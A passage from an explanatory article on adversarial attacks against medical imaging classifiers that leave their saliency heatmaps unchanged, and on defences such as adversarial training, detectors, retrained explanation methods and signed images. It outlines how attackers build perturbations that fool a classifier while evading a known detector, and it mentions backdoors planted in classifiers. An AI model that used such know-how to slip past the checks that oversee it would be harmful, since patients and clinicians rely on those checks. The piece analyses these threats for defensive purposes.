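Highlighting may also encourage clinicians to see something that isn't there. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, radiologists described areas of lung CT scans that software had marked as relevant to its diagnosis. They agreed on the main label for only 12% of the areas. A clinician can interpret an unlabelled coloured patch in many ways, although software that writes "atelectasis" beside it would reduce the possibilities.

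*FUTURE-AI* (2021) cites a study in which ten ophthalmologists diagnosed diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, with the help of AI predictions and integrated-gradients maps. It reports that the maps led to "over-estimation of normal cases", which presumably means that the ophthalmologists judged healthy eyes to be diseased. A false alarm with a plausible map would push clinicians towards the same mistake. The biased model at Michigan pushed clinicians towards it even when the map highlighted areas outside the lungs.

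A clinician who isn't misled by either attack would still have little reason to suspect one. Classifiers also miss findings and raise false alarms on unaltered radiographs, so the clinician would correct the report and move on to the next patient.

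## What can prevent or detect the manipulation?

An attacker has to change the image somewhere between the scanner and the classifier. In most hospitals, images travel from the scanner to a PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores them and sends them to workstations and AI software. According to *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, an attacker could alter images before the classifier receives them, compromise the systems that process them, or modify data as it moves between systems.

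The attacker also needs to know details of the classifier. Attacks on chest radiographs were much weaker when the attacker didn't have its architecture and weights. A vendor's engineers know the weights but may not have access to a hospital's image archive, while hospital staff can often access the images but not the weights.

### Who might try it, and has anyone?

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI, sort possible attackers by motive and access:

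| Attacker | Possible motive | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Avoid a stigmatising diagnosis or move up a waiting list for surgery | Only data the patient supplies, for example through telemedicine |
| Clinician or other staff | Bill for unnecessary treatment | Images and the software's answers, but not its weights |
| Provider of cloud-based AI | Obtain private data | Possibly the training data and the model itself |
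| Insurer or similar organisation | Profit from the software's decisions | Very little without a partner |
| Criminal | Extortion or disruption | Archives and outdated operating systems with known flaws |

*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) also describes a scenario in which a drug company alters follow-up scans to make its product look effective.

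Many of these people have easier options than a map-preserving attack. For example, a clinician who wants to bill for unnecessary treatment can write a false report. Chang and colleagues illustrate the financial motive with a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people over a scheme that caused $1.6 billion in losses, but that case involved general healthcare fraud rather than an attack on AI. Preserving the heatmap is worth the effort only if somebody checks it before acting on the prediction, so an attacker who wants to fool an insurer's automated claims system doesn't need to preserve it.

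According to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), cyberattacks on hospitals have reached unprecedented levels, and radiology departments are particularly vulnerable. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, reports that widely used imaging software was recalled because of a critical security flaw. Mirsky and colleagues, who made the fake lung cancers, also had a tester plant a small computer in a hospital's radiology department, with the hospital's permission, and intercepted scans. These sources show that attackers could reach medical images, but not that a criminal has altered one to fool a classifier.

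One website claims that this has happened. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* describes an attack at an NHS trust in the east of England, which it says the trust confirmed in May 2026. Somebody supposedly added the same perturbation, of at most four grey levels, to between 340 and 400 chest radiographs over six weeks to make the software miss findings. The article names neither the trust nor the vendor, and a search of the web and news found no confirmation. The details are also hard to reconcile. The perturbation was meant to produce confident negative predictions, with scores near 0, but the vendor reportedly noticed it because scores had moved towards the middle of the range. Even if the story is true, it describes an attack on predictions, with no attempt to preserve heatmaps.

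Researchers have demonstrated the weakness, but there is no confirmed case of anyone exploiting it against patients. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attack could easily be mistaken for an ordinary error.

### Training on perturbed images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the classifier while it is still learning. For each batch of training images, a program finds perturbations that increase the classifier's loss, and the classifier then learns to give the right answer anyway. Formally, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

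max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ)

where L is the loss and y the correct label.

Adversarial training works by making the logit less responsive to small changes in the image. In the linear example, a perturbation of 2.3 grey levels lowered the logit by 4.60. If the training made every weight ten times smaller, the same perturbation would lower the logit by only 0.46, and the probability of atelectasis would fall from 67.1% to about 56% instead of 2%. The attacker would need a perturbation of 23 grey levels to get the original effect.

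Han and colleagues explain that adversarial training, which doesn't use the heatmap, shrinks both the gradient and the Hessian. A smaller gradient makes the prediction harder to change, but a smaller Hessian keeps the gradient map stable even if the prediction changes. Adversarial training can therefore prevent a map-preserving attack, but it doesn't make a successful one easier to notice.

Han and colleagues tested adversarial training on CheXpert radiographs, CT scans of lung nodules and MRI scans of knees. On radiographs, perturbations of up to ε = 0.01 badly misled an ordinary ResNet-50, while a version trained on perturbations of up to 0.005 lost little performance. On the smaller CT and MRI datasets, adversarial training significantly reduced the AUC on unperturbed images. The drop was smaller on the radiograph dataset, which had 191,027 training images.

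To avoid this loss, they changed the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network according to their mean and spread. Perturbed images have different statistics from ordinary ones, so the researchers gave the network a separate set of these layers for each type of image and shared all other weights. The network's AUC did not differ significantly from that of an ordinarily trained network. On 22,433 radiographs from another collection, it performed similarly to the ordinarily trained network overall, but slightly worse on cardiomegaly, edema and atelectasis.

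One network may not be able to offer full accuracy and full protection at the same time. A hospital doesn't know which images are perturbed, so it would have to choose one set of layers for every image. Han and colleagues attribute the preserved accuracy to lighter smoothing of the layers for ordinary images, but lighter smoothing could also make those layers easier to attack.

Six radiologists also rated the gradient maps of 100 images of each kind. The scale ran from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (clearly pointed to the disease).

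| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with two sets of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, but the ordinary maps were so close to noise that almost anything would have been better. Even the best average ratings are only about half of the maximum. The ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. If an attack succeeded, a more plausible map could make the wrong answer more convincing.

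Later findings differ on whether training a network to resist attacks lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. *Secure Diagnostics* took five networks that other researchers had already trained to resist attacks on everyday photographs, and retrained only the last layer to recognise fractures. On ordinary radiographs, their accuracy was 97.6% to 99.2%, compared with 93.5% for a standard network. Under an attack with ε = 4/255, their accuracy was 69% to 87%, while the standard network got every image wrong. But the standard network might have caught up on ordinary radiographs if all its layers had been retrained, not just the last. The most robust network still misclassified 13% of the attacked images, about 16 times its error rate on ordinary ones.

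Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, found that adversarial training had limited benefit on mammograms, for which they had only 1,696 lesions. That fits Han and colleagues' finding that its drawbacks are greatest when training data are scarce. The method is therefore likely to work best for common findings with many examples. Even in the CheXpert tests, it made the classifier less accurate and less stable for pneumonia, which appears in only 2.4% of the collection.

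### Smoother gradients and guaranteed maps

Other defences aim to stabilise the heatmap. The simplest is to penalise a large Hessian during training, so that the gradient changes more slowly from one image to the next. Chen and colleagues, who derived the bound on pixel rankings, found that this isn't enough. If two pixels have scores of 0.50 and 0.49, even a tiny change can reverse their order. Their training method, R2ET, therefore also widens the gap between the highest-scoring pixels and the rest:

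total loss = classification loss − λ₁ × (sum of the gaps) + λ₂ × ‖H‖

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) prove in *Robust Ranking Explanations* that their training method is equivalent to a form of adversarial training against attacks on the feature ranking. It needs less computation because it does not compute an attack at every step. They tested it on tabular data, small photographs, handwritten digits and brain networks. The top-ranked features became more stable under attack, and the models remained accurate.

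The choice of saliency method also affects stability. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues attacked ten methods on three medical datasets, using eight networks in total. Their attack lowers the scores of the pixels that mattered most in the original map without changing the prediction. Some methods were clearly more robust to it than others, but under ordinary disturbances such as JPEG compression, speckle noise and reduced contrast, no method was best by every measure. Because these disturbances can also change heatmaps, a hospital that treated every changed heatmap as a sign of an attack would get false alarms from compressed files.

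Certified stability replaces such tests with a proof. For example, a certificate might guarantee that no perturbation below a given size ε can push more than ten of the 50 highest-scoring pixels out of the top 50. This would limit map-shifting attacks below that size, including ones not yet devised.

Such a certificate does not protect against a map-preserving attack, because the attacker wants the map to stay the same. The linear classifier, for instance, would qualify for a perfect certificate even though it is easy to fool, so a vendor could truthfully advertise its heatmap as provably stable.

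Two other guarantees would be relevant. The first is a certificate proving that no perturbation below ε can reverse the prediction. Adversarial training does not provide this, because it shows resistance only to the attacks the developer has tried. The second would ensure that the heatmap changes visibly whenever the prediction changes by more than a certain amount. The bound that Zhang, Wang and colleagues proved for integrated gradients is a step toward this, but it is too loose to guarantee a visible change.

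### Several saliency methods, or a retrained one

Heatmaps can sometimes expose an attack. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which Nwadike and colleagues planted a backdoor in a chest radiograph classifier and showed that explanations could reveal it while the classifier was in use. However, unlike later backdoors, this one was not designed to stay hidden from the explanation.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose two ways to make heatmaps more useful against attackers who try to preserve them. The first is to draw maps with several saliency methods that rely on different aspects of the network. An image perturbed to preserve the CAM map might still change the MASK map, and disagreement between the two would be a warning. The researchers did not build such a system, and they point out two problems. Saliency methods often disagree on ordinary images too, so the software would have to distinguish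 suspicious disagreement from the usual kind. An attacker who knows that several methods are used can also search for a perturbation that preserves all their maps.

An ensemble of gradient-based methods would add little protection, since most of their maps stayed similar under the same perturbation on chest radiographs. Combining Grad-CAM with a method such as MASK would be more promising, because in the rerun of ADV² the MASK map changed a lot even when the attacker tried to preserve it. But nobody has measured how large and consistent that change would be on radiographs, or how often the two maps disagree without an attack.

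The second proposal, adversarial interpretation distillation (AID), retrains the saliency method. It applies to methods such as RTS, in which a second network draws the map. During training, a program runs ADV² on each image x to produce an attacked version x*, and the second network learns to minimise

ordinary map loss − Σᵢ |gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x*)|

where g is the map. The subtracted term rewards the network for drawing a different map when the image has been attacked.

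Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared ordinary RTS with a version retrained in this way. Under ADV², the ordinary version still produced maps close to the originals, but the retrained version produced clearly different ones. Retraining barely changed the maps for normal images. The retrained version also reacted more strongly than the ordinary one to random noise that made the classifier give wrong answers, so it had not just learned to recognise the traces of one attack.

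This is the only defence here that directly targets the stable heatmap, but it has not been shown to work for the methods most common in radiology. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients follow a fixed formula and have no second network to retrain, so a developer would have to change the classifier instead. Clinicians never see the original map, so a different one helps them only if it looks wrong. If the retrained network moved the heat from one plausible part of the lung to another, they would not notice. The software could raise an alarm itself, but it would then be used as a detector rather than an explanation.

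### Automatic detectors

A detector is a separate model that checks images for perturbations before they reach the classifier. It can detect patterns that people can't, because a computed perturbation leaves statistical traces even when it changes each pixel by only one grey level.

Joel and colleagues trained five detectors on CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. Two were convolutional networks, and the other three applied simpler statistical methods to features that a network had extracted. The table shows results for a PGD attack with ε = 0.004, or about one grey level. Detector accuracy is the share of all images, normal and attacked, that the detector labelled correctly.

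| | CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy on normal images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 92.4% |
| Classifier accuracy on attacked images | 25.6% | 23.9% | 7.7% |
| ResNet detector | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet detector | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Random forest detector | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

The best detectors far outperformed the two radiologists who tried to spot perturbed chest radiographs, although the detectors and radiologists were tested on different images and tasks. But rare attacks are as much of a problem for detectors as for radiologists. If one scan in 1,000 were perturbed, a detector that labelled 90% of both normal and perturbed scans correctly would raise about 110 false alarms for every attack it caught, and staff would probably switch it off.

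The detectors also did worse on smaller perturbations. Joel and colleagues consider this a minor problem because weaker attacks do less damage. That may be true of their classifiers, but the tissue classifier that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues attacked failed completely on stomach cancers at less than half the nominal ε in the table.

Joel and colleagues also compared detectors with adversarial training, on test sets in which half of the images were attacked:

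| Defence | CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| ResNet detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

Neither defence was consistently better. The comparison favours the detector because the researchers excluded the attacked images it caught, so it was not penalised for leaving them undiagnosed, while a classifier with adversarial training had to diagnose every image. In a hospital, an image the detector rejects still needs a diagnosis, but a radiologist can provide it without the software.

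All these attacks were aimed at the classifier alone. An attacker who knows the detector can include it in the search, in the same way that ADV² includes the heatmap:

prediction loss + λ × map loss + μ × detector loss

The last term is low when the detector classifies the image as normal. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner used new loss functions to defeat all ten published detectors they tested. Their images were not medical, and each extra goal makes the search harder, so a detector could still force the attacker to use a larger perturbation or give up on keeping the heatmap unchanged. However, the rates in the first table apply only to an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists.

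Detectors trained on pixel noise may also miss other kinds of manipulation. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* warns that defences against small pixel changes may not work against images altered by a generative model. General-purpose AI models are not reliable detectors either. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* reports that four of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, told real radiographs from fake ones with 57% to 85% accuracy.

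A vendor can also monitor the classifier's scores over time, as AI Security Wire recommends. If 5% of a hospital's radiographs normally score above the threshold for effusion and the share suddenly falls to 1%, the cause may be an attack or just a new scanner. Monitoring could expose an attack on hundreds of patients, but an attack on one patient would be indistinguishable from daily variation.

### Signed images and secured archives

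A digital signature can reveal that an image has been altered, even if the perturbation is tiny and leaves the heatmap unchanged. When the scanner produces an image, it computes a short code, called a hash, from the whole file and encrypts it with a secret key. The AI software later recomputes the hash and uses a matching public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has changed even one pixel by one grey level, the two hashes will differ. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already has a place for such signatures.

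A signature protects an image only between signing and checking. It doesn't help if the attacker controls the scanner, steals the key, or alters the image after the check. A patient who sends in a photograph of a skin lesion can perturb it before any hospital system signs it. Hospitals also change images for legitimate reasons, such as to compress them or remove names, and each change invalidates the signature. Every program that makes such changes would need a key to sign the new version, which would give attackers more keys to steal.

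The check must cover the model as well as the image. Attackers who alter the classifier's weights or plant a backdoor can make it misclassify correctly signed radiographs. A vendor can sign the weights file, and the software can refuse to run if the signature doesn't match. The signature doesn't help if the file already contained a backdoor when the vendor signed it.

Encrypted connections protect images in transit, and strict limits on accounts make stored images harder to alter. Health Imaging reports a warning that AI adds image sources outside a radiology practice's control, any of which could send manipulated files to an otherwise secure PACS. It also reports that no attack through the DICOM preamble, a section at the start of each file, had been publicly disclosed. A hospital can also compare the image the AI received with the archived copy. This would reveal a change made on the way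 to the AI, as in the alleged NHS attack, but not one made before archiving.

The Straits Times reports that researchers who studied GPT-4o radiographs suggest invisible watermarks, which store information in an image's pixels. Whether a watermark helps against perturbations depends on its design. One built to survive compression would probably also survive a change of two grey levels, so it could confirm where the image came from without revealing the attack. A fragile watermark, which breaks when any pixel changes, would reveal it. But inserting a watermark alters the image slightly, whereas a digital signature detects changes without altering the pixels.

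Of the defences in this section, signatures are best suited to a map-preserving attack by an outsider, because they work regardless of the classifier, the saliency method or the size of the perturbation. However, they don't make the classifier more reliable on genuine images, and a radiologist can't use them to judge whether to believe its heatmap.

### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. Diagnostic imaging software generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it as a medical device. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such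 as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes model evasion among the risks that manufacturers should consider. In model evasion, someone alters an input to cause a wrong classification. The agency's general cybersecurity guidance recommends that devices check whether incoming data has been modified, which a digital signature would let them do. Neither document is legally binding.

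The AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, using any available interpretation tools, but it prescribes no test of those tools. The FDA's draft goes further, cautioning that poorly designed visualisations can mislead users and recommending that manufacturers validate visualisations through appropriate testing. However, it does not specify a test of whether the heatmap responds when an attack changes the prediction. A manufacturer could therefore test its classifier against perturbations and its heatmaps on ordinary radiographs, and still not know what the heatmaps show when an attack succeeds.
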